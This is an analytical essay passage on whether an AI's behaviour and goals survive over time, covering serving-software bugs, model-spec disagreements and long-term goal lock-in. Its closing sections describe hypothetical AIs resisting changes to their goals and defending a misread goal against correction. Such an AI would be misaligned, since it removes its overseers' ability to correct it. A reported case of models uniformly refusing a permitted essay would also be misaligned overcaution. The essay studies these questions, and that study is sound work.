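Kimi K2 can use tools, such as web search, by writing a request in a set format. In a test with 4,000 prompts, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The published model produced 218 when an engineer ran the same test with vLLM, an open-source serving program, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

The main cause was in the template. A prompt for Kimi K2 should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a setting in the tokenizer's code adds it. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that the code lists by name, and Moonshot's code didn't list this one. vLLM dropped the setting without warning, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

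The engineer also found two smaller problems. vLLM turned empty messages into a more complicated structure, which the template printed into the prompt as a fragment of code. vLLM also discarded usable calls because they were labelled "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer settings, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, so the service's perfect score is partly due to software outside the model.

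Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares outside providers running the model. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |

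Nebius's version attempted about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's. Moonshot also scored how closely each service matched its own in deciding when to call a tool, and Nebius got 50.6%. When Moonshot compared its own service with itself, the average was only 84%, because the test used a temperature above zero. Some providers may also have compressed the weights.

In 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and others, and says a significant share of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong values for settings such as temperature. "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too," the company wrote. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two large servers and needs Moonshot's own service as a reference, much as the Domesday volunteers needed a working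 machine.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Even the company that trained a model can run it wrongly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some answers from its Claude models got worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic had accidentally sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers. On some servers, a faulty setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer.

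The hardest fault to find was in the step that picks the next token. A compiler made the chips do some of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit numbers. The two sets of results could differ on which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug it had been hiding. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and models, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

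Anthropic's usual tests didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could look at. The company started investigating because users complained.

Users complained again in early 2026, about the programming tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the serving software was working normally, but Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some long sessions. Anthropic had also added a system-prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed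 the instruction.

### Running a saved model in fifty years

In all these cases, people were changing software to make it faster, cheaper or more convenient, not trying to keep a model's behaviour fixed for centuries, and the effects showed up within months. An archive could freeze one version of everything, and the thousand identical answers about Feynman show that exact repetition is possible when engineers design for it. The cases show that intact weights aren't enough to keep a model's behaviour the same, but they don't show how fast a carefully preserved model would change, or whether it would change at all.

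In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used heavily inside the company from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and keep the record. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, but it did not promise to keep the software that runs them.

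For now, Anthropic can test its plan by keeping an old model in service. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It hasn't promised to do this for every model, because the cost rises with each one it serves. A reader of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested restarting old models occasionally instead, noting that this would cost more if the software they depend on was hard to install. Restarts would also reveal missing pieces while somebody could still replace them.

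Someone who wanted to run one of these models in fifty years would need more than the weights:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| A description of the network's structure | To put each weight in the right place in the calculation |
| The tokenizer and prompt template | To give the model text in the form it learned |
| The number format, temperature and other settings | To pick tokens in the same way |
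| The serving software with its libraries, or a full account of what it did | To carry out the calculation |
| System prompts, tools and any filters | To reproduce what users actually dealt with |
| Sample prompts, with their token numbers and the model's probabilities | To check that the rebuilt model works |

The original serving software may be the hardest item to keep usable. Of the 200 serving programs and services Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without an update to their main code. The programs also rely on particular GPUs, a dependence Rosenthal already considered a problem for emulating games. A future programmer might do better to write new software from a good description. A language model's core calculation is long but repetitive, and probably much easier to describe than everything a word processor does.

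New software would round differently, so the rebuilt model wouldn't always produce the same texts as the original. The sample probabilities would help distinguish rounding from mistakes in the rebuild. If the rebuilt model gave 46.6% where the original gave 46.7%, rounding could be the reason, but a missing marker in the template would probably cause much larger differences. Somebody would still have to decide how large a difference to accept.

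A company may also not last fifty years. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so libraries can't keep spare copies as they do with journals. Anyone who wanted to store a goal in a model's weights would have to solve these problems too.

### One specification, five models

A goal written as plain text avoids most of this machinery, but a reader still has to interpret it. AI companies write down how they want their models to behave and use the documents in training. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026 and warned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". If a model's behaviour departs from such a document, the text may be unclear, or the training may have failed to teach it.

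In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where models disagree. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. The team also made versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

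Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (an answer that strongly opposes a value) to 6 (one that strongly favours it), and the team used the scale to score every response. There was substantial disagreement across most of the models on more than 70,000 of the about 300,000 distinct requests.

Models from different companies have different rules, so the more telling test involved five OpenAI models and the specification that OpenAI had published for them. Three AI judges each received the full specification, a request and a response, and decided whether the response complied. The team took the majority verdict, counting "ambiguous" as a failure:

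| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the 12 models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's five disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five answers are very different, at least one ought to satisfy a clear rule. So where all five failed, Zhang and colleagues suspected the specification itself, and they found conflicting passages in it. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. If a request could serve research or do damage, a model breaks the first principle by refusing and the second by answering.

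The judges provide better evidence of ambiguity, because they all read the same text and the same response. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of verdicts. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. The specification's wording allows both readings, but the judges also had different training, and some of their verdicts may have been inconsistent.

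Other cases point to training as the cause. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification says that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and gives the example of writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Their shared refusal seems to conflict with this guidance. Zhang and colleagues also see a conflict between the guidance and the requirement to be accurate, so the text may be partly responsible.

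Some differences in behaviour break no rule. For example, the specification doesn't define how helpful a refusal should be. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence from household items, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others only refused. The judges accepted all of these answers.

A company could separate the two causes by training two copies of one model in the same way, except that an unclear passage in the specification would be clarified for one of them. If that copy behaved more consistently, ambiguity would be the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models, and the five they compared differ in size and age as well as training. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, almost a year before the version of the specification that the judges read, although OpenAI kept updating the model.

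The 70,000 disagreements are also weak evidence about everyday use, because the team designed the requests to be difficult and then selected the ones on which the models disagreed. AI models wrote the requests and judged the answers, and o3 was both a judge and one of the models tested. Only one company's specification was detailed enough to test in this way.

The models in the study all came out within about a year and a half of each other, so the study can't show how readings of a text drift over centuries. Readings may drift less if a single system keeps the same interpreter throughout, or more if later interpreters learn from a different world. OpenAI can also settle a disputed case by adding an example to its specification, which a system that had locked the text of its goal couldn't do without changing the goal.

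## Does preserving a goal's encoding preserve the goal?

OpenAI can settle disputes about its specification because the people who wrote it can still say what they meant. A goal that had to last for millions of years would outlive its authors. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that it could survive anyway in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the AI research group Forethought. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think an institution that relied on AGI could then pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is.

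### The case for yes

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a written goal can leave later cases unsettled. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, recorded too little of their thinking for anybody to work out how they would have judged the dilemmas that new technology creates. With AGI, people could store a whole mind instead of a text, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing the goal and its awkward cases with the people who chose it. When a hard case came up, the institution pursuing the goal would start the stored mind, describe the case and ask for a judgment. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to ensure reverence for a particular religion.

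The stored mind would be a very large file. The simplest way to protect it is to keep several copies and go by the majority. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Error-correcting codes achieve the same with less storage. A theorem in information theory shows that, under certain assumptions, adding a modest proportion of extra data to a long enough message can make the risk of error arbitrarily small.

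A mind also has to run, and small errors could build up over a long calculation. The remedy is to split the calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and feed the most common result into the next part. Duplication only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a million steps would need about twice as much duplication as one of a thousand steps for the same overall risk of error.

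The institution would also spread its copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and replace any it lost. Destroying them all would take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he compares reloading the original AI to check its successors to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

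Formation Research, a group concerned about values or regimes becoming permanently fixed, accepts a very strong form of the claim, writing that digital systems could preserve values "impeccably". Finnveden and colleagues are more careful, writing that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI has to keep learning to be useful. If its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as a human's seem to be, learning may change them. Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument about storage solid and their argument about stable motives somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

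### An error that every copy shares

Error-correcting codes rely on errors being largely independent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors from large events, such as a meteor hitting a computer, are not independent, and they rely on distant copies to protect against such events. But distant copies don't help if every site misinterprets its copy in the same way.

Suppose each copy of a goal has an independent 1% chance of damage over some period, and the institution follows the majority. With three copies, the majority fails if two or more are damaged, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Now add a separate 1% chance that the institution misreads all the copies in the same way, perhaps because new software has changed what one of the goal's terms refers to. The total risk is then 0.01 + 0.99p, where p is the chance that the majority fails, so adding copies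 cannot reduce the risk below 1%.

| Copies | Chance that damage changes the majority | Total risk with a 1% chance of shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 1.00003% |

Going from one copy to three roughly halves the total risk. After that, more copies make almost no difference.

The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often an advanced AI would misread its own goal. But small shared risks accumulate over long periods. If the same risks recurred every century and the institution repaired its copies in between, seven copies would have about a 0.3% chance of ever losing their majority in a million years. The chance of avoiding a shared misreading would be about 37% after 10,000 years and practically zero after a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the institution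 would need a shared risk below about 0.007% a century. That may be achievable if the world becomes more stable and misreadings become rarer, or if somebody can notice and reverse a misreading.

If a faulty update deletes every copy of a file, the loss is obvious. The loss is hard to notice if the update instead makes every site misread its copy in the same way, because the sites' readings still match.

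### A corridor with an extra square

An AI could misread its goal because it learned more about the world, even if its software had no fault. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

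De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so it gives the fourth square a value of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The stored goal is still 0, 0, 0, 1, and every copy matches, but it has no entry for a fifth square. Software that applied the fourth entry to the fourth square would make the agent stop one step short of the end. LibreOffice failed in a similar way when it read the wrong column of van der Knijff's spreadsheet.

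De Blanc looked for a translation from the new squares to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction, that would let each model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts there what a step to the right will do, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the matches in the second column below. The last column applies his translation to a different goal, standing in the old third square:

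| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would expect. For the other goal, it gives half marks to the new middle square, and it's unclear whether that is right. In the old corridor, the third square was both "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end". In the new one, the first description fits square 4 and the second fits square 3. Whoever set the goal never had to choose between the descriptions, so the stored goal doesn't record a choice.

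De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He meant the paper as a starting point. He also considered defining goals by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. But people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerned only its sensors might tamper with the sensors instead.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to keep an AI's goal separate from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit formula, so that learning wouldn't alter it. The corridor agent already has a goal like this. Learning about the fifth square doesn't alter the goal, but the agent can't use the goal again without a translation. A stored mind might cope better, since it could think about why somebody wanted it at the right end of the corridor, but that thinking could change its values.

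### When a concept is sure to translate

De Blanc gives a more realistic case, in which an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the old idea of an atom.

Temperature may still be a fairly safe thing to put in a goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains the information needed to recover a concept. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each uses some unobserved quantity to explain everything the parts have in common. The first agent's quantity is sure to be recoverable from the second agent's, whatever that is, if it meets two conditions:

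1. Once the agent knows the quantity, learning about one part tells it nothing more about the other.
2. The agent can work out the quantity from either part alone.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, a translation is guaranteed only if both conditions hold. Temperature meets both for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. The portions have the same temperature, so the agent can work it out from either one. Once the agent knows the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other. The bias of a loaded die meets only one of the conditions if the "parts" are single rolls. Once the agent knows the bias, one roll gives no further information about another, but nobody can work out the bias from one roll.

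This helps with some goals, but only if the old and new models agree in their predictions about the parts in question. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it and choose to use it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that many situations have no such quantity, and that the useful cases are usually approximate. Showing that "democracy" meets the conditions would be much harder than showing that temperature does.

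### Ghosts and other things that may not exist

*The Pointers Problem*, a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of this problem that human goals have before any AI learns anything. People care about things such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. Those things are part of a person's model of the world, which may be wrong. The pointers problem is to identify what corresponds to them in the real world or in somebody else's model.

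Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help has two bad options. It can adopt the person's model of the world and make wrong predictions, or it can use a better model in which the goal refers to nothing.

Asking people to judge the results doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which is best. One world has a genocide in a country that rarely appears in the news. The person may not notice it in the pictures, so the AI may learn only that people dislike genocides they hear about.

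He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a completely different model could probably learn to recognise it.

In archivists' terms, a person's model of the world is part of the representation information for their goals. Storing that model with the goal would let a later reader see what the person had in mind. It would also preserve the person's mistakes, and somebody would have to decide which to correct.

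### Do symbols fix their own meaning?

Philosophers have asked whether anything inside a mind or a machine could settle what its symbols mean. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have had the same state of mind when they said "water", but Putnam argued that they were referring to different liquids. If he was right, even a perfect copy of a mind leaves out part of what fixes the meaning of its words, because that part lies in the surroundings where the mind learned them.

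The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains an argument about rules from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both rules, because all the numbers involved were below 57.

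Even if the person learned a general instruction and didn't just memorise examples, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too. Kripke thought that building the rule into a machine wouldn't settle the matter either, because real machines break down, and nobody can call an output a malfunction without already knowing which rule the machine was supposed to follow.

Taken literally, this would mean that nobody has ever meant anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". The argument gives no reason to expect a working adding program to suddenly start answering 5. The sceptic's rule looks silly because everyone already knows how addition continues. It's much less obvious how "one step from the right end" continues when the corridor grows, or how "democracy" continues in a society of digital minds. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation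 Problem* (2021) makes the related point that capable machines may find valid readings of a rule that the people who wrote it would never have approved. For example, a machine told to collect as many paperclips as possible might steal them.

So agreement on past cases is weak evidence about new kinds of case. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. It reports that models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed abruptly on longer numbers.

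Kripke's own solution was that a community keeps its members' usage consistent by correcting them. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test has no such community, only a fixed record of past judgments. An institution pursuing a goal would be in the same position once the people who set the goal were gone. It could preserve thousands of their rulings, but they couldn't correct how it applied those rulings to new cases.

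### Keeping the interpreter as well

The natural response is to preserve the interpreter along with the goal, which is what Finnveden and colleagues mean by storing a mind. Archives have similarly used emulators for the Domesday discs and van der Knijff's spreadsheets.

The stored interpreter is also data, however, so something has to run it. For a neural network, that means serving software, number formats and chips, all of which can change the model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. An institution could handle this better than most archives because it would never need to stop running. Each time it replaced its hardware, it could run the old and new systems side by side on the same cases. The Domesday volunteers had to get a defunct machine working again before they could make that comparison.

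A preserved interpreter can also become incompatible with the systems around it, as CERN's frozen analysis software did. A frozen mind would have a subtler problem, because it might run perfectly and still know nothing about the things it had to judge.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting a system to a state the institution has tested, so that its values don't shift as it learns. For important decisions, the institution would start the original mind afresh and tell it only what it needed to know.

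The LOCKSS plan to convert old formats from the original file each time supports this. A restarted judge would likewise interpret the original goal directly instead of inheriting a long series of earlier reinterpretations.

But somebody has to tell the judge about the present. Suppose an institution exists to protect fish, and its founders counted whales as fish, as many people did before modern biology. Centuries later, it restarts its judge and asks whether to keep protecting whales. The judge may well say no if the briefing begins with the discovery that whales are mammals, but may say yes if it begins with the founders' letters about saving whales. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that such essential information can cause drift or ambiguity, and that different summaries of a complicated case might lead to different judgments.

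Formation Research recommends restarts for the opposite purpose, to end an undesirable regime. It suggests that a restarted AI would return to its earlier goals in a world that had since changed, and so might lose power. Both proposals could be right, because a restart can restore the AI's original judgment but not the world in which that judgment made sense.

### Asking several judges

An institution could start many copies of the judge, give each a different summary of the case with the arguments in a different order, and compare their verdicts. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others. Finnveden and colleagues think this would remove a lot of the arbitrariness. In the whale case, the copies would probably disagree, and the institution would at least learn that the briefing mattered.

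LOCKSS shows that voting among copies can work well against independent damage, but comparing copies can't remove a flaw they all share, such as a pressing fault in the Domesday discs. Copies of one mind would likewise share any mistaken idea its founders taught it, so the mistake would appear in every copy's verdict.

Using different judges would reduce the risk more than adding copies. In the earlier calculation, each copy had about a 2% chance of failing, half of it from shared misreading. If the institution used three separately built judges with the same 2% chance of failing, but only a quarter of that risk was shared, the overall risk would fall from 1.03% to about 0.57%. Adding identical copies could not achieve this, because the shared 1% would remain. These figures are also invented, and real judges might share more than their designers realised. The institution might also never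 get separate judges, as libraries never got alternatives to the LOCKSS software.

Different judges also disagree when nothing has gone wrong. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies AI systems that follow written rules, finds that even well-formed rules can produce inconsistent interpretations. In a close LOCKSS vote, a librarian opens the files and looks for the better copy. The institution would have no one like the librarian to ask, because its founders would be dead and the judges are already its best record of what the founders thought.

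Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central authority decide what the goal means and that every other system check that it follows the authority's rulings. This would prevent different parts of the institution from drifting apart and coming into conflict. But any mistake by the authority would spread everywhere at once, so they propose that several interpreters agree before a ruling takes effect.

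### Stopping the world from changing

If new situations cause misreadings, an institution could try to prevent new situations. Finnveden and colleagues describe increasingly drastic ways to do this. The institution might keep its AI systems away from arguments that seem to change their values, forbid some kinds of philosophy, or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress and most social change. Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values could remain stable if nobody thought hard enough to find the flaw. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could stagnate completely.

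The web's main formats give this reply some support, since they have stayed readable partly by changing slowly. Similarly, an archive would rarely have to update its documentation if its readers' knowledge never changed.

A complete halt would require enormous power over everyone else, and it couldn't last forever. In one or two billion years the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, and a civilisation that had stopped inventing things might not be able to leave. Even in a stagnant world, people would have new disputes, and climates and species would change.

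Stopping change could also defeat the goal. Finnveden and colleagues mention the goal of always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. If those people would have wanted medicine to improve, an institution that stopped research to protect their wishes from misinterpretation would be going against those wishes. Unlike the other replies, which are meant to help apply the goal correctly to new cases, stopping change reduces the number of new cases and risks violating the goal in old ones.

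### Telling drift from learning

All these precautions depend on the institution recognising when an AI's values have drifted, as opposed to when it has learned something and reacted sensibly. Finnveden and colleagues say the answer will depend on the goal, and offer three signs of drift:

| Sign of drift | What it would show in the whale case |
|---|---|
| The AI's wishes plainly contradict values that the original version stated clearly | Drift, if the founders wrote "including whales", but otherwise nothing |
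| A short but accurate summary of the AI's wishes would convince the original version that it had broken a rule | Probably drift, if the summary is "we no longer protect whales" |
| The verdict depends on something that the AI itself thinks should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments | Drift or ambiguity, if changing the order of the briefing changes the answer |

The second sign is the most useful because it can work even in cases the founders never considered. The institution could have other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would alarm its original version. But such a search would also find cases of learning. Suppose the original version believed in ghosts and the later one has stopped trying to please them. The summary "We have abandoned the ghosts" would be accurate and would horrify the original, but most outsiders would say the later version had learned something.

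The summary "We protect every fish, and have found out that whales aren't fish" is as accurate as the one that alarmed the original judge, and it might satisfy that judge. The two summaries differ on whether the founders cared about a biological group or about the large animals they saw in the sea, a distinction the founders may never have made. The rescuers of the Domesday discs had to make a similar choice about whether the speckles were part of the pictures, and they could argue about it among themselves because they knew what each version was for.

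When the judges can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues advise the institution to pick an option that may not be the best but is definitely not catastrophic. Here it could keep protecting whales, though that option is less clearly safe if the whales are eating the last of the fish.

An institution that always chose the cautious option might be extremely stable while following a reading that its founders would have rejected. None of the three signs would reveal a misunderstanding that the original judge had from the start. A misreading is therefore little comfort to anyone worried about a bad regime lasting forever, because the regime could last just as long with a goal that nobody had chosen.

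### How an AI differs from a file

The archives' experience may be too gloomy a guide in some ways. Domesday had no department responsible for it, and JADE's data survived because a few physicists rescued them. A rich institution whose main purpose was to preserve its goal would put far more effort into doing so. It could test its judges on huge numbers of simulated cases and look for changes in their internal calculations.

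A rough interpretation is also good enough for some goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction needn't treat every borderline case as its makers would have, as long as it stops flagrant violations. Historians can likewise use the imperfect transcriptions from Notre-Dame. But the corridor agent has to reach exactly the right square, because the one next to it is worth nothing.

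The biggest difference is that an AI can actively interpret its goal and have a reason to protect it, while a file can't prevent software from misreading it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any effective goal-directed system would try to keep its goal from changing. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime and has to choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips today. If one of them would also turn it into a cake-maker, it should choose the other, because a cake-maker would produce no more paperclips.

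Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute part of this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that gives up its goal never fails by its own standards, because by the time the paperclips go unmade, it no longer wants them. Critics replied in a LessWrong discussion that the agent acts against its goal earlier, when it still wants paperclips and knowingly chooses something that will prevent them. Southan answered that the paper claims only that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, and that an AI might still keep it for other reasons.

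An agent designed to judge the whole future by its present values has a reason to protect them. One designed to judge each moment by the values it will have at the time does not, and a commenter in the same discussion noted that it might prefer to give itself very easy goals. The first design seems more natural for anyone who wants a goal to last, so this motive to protect values probably does support answering yes.

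An agent can protect its goal only as it currently understands it. If it learns that a coming change would make it misread the goal, it has a strong reason to prevent that change. Once it has misread the goal, it has the same reason to defend the misreading, and it would see any attempt to restore the original meaning as a threat to its goal. Extra copies and voting would then help preserve the mistake, much as a LOCKSS box replaces a good copy if nearly all the others share the same damage.

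Archivists also have an easier test of success. An emulator of the Domesday system works if it shows what the original showed in 1986. A preserved goal has to produce the right answers to questions nobody had asked when its authors were alive, so there are often no earlier answers to check against.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in an archive. Misreading the Domesday discs did not damage them, so several groups could try again over the next 20 years with different methods. An AI acts on its reading of its goal, and its actions may be irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution strong enough to stop anyone else from building a serious rival. If it misread its goal, outsiders who understood the goal better might have no way to correct it.
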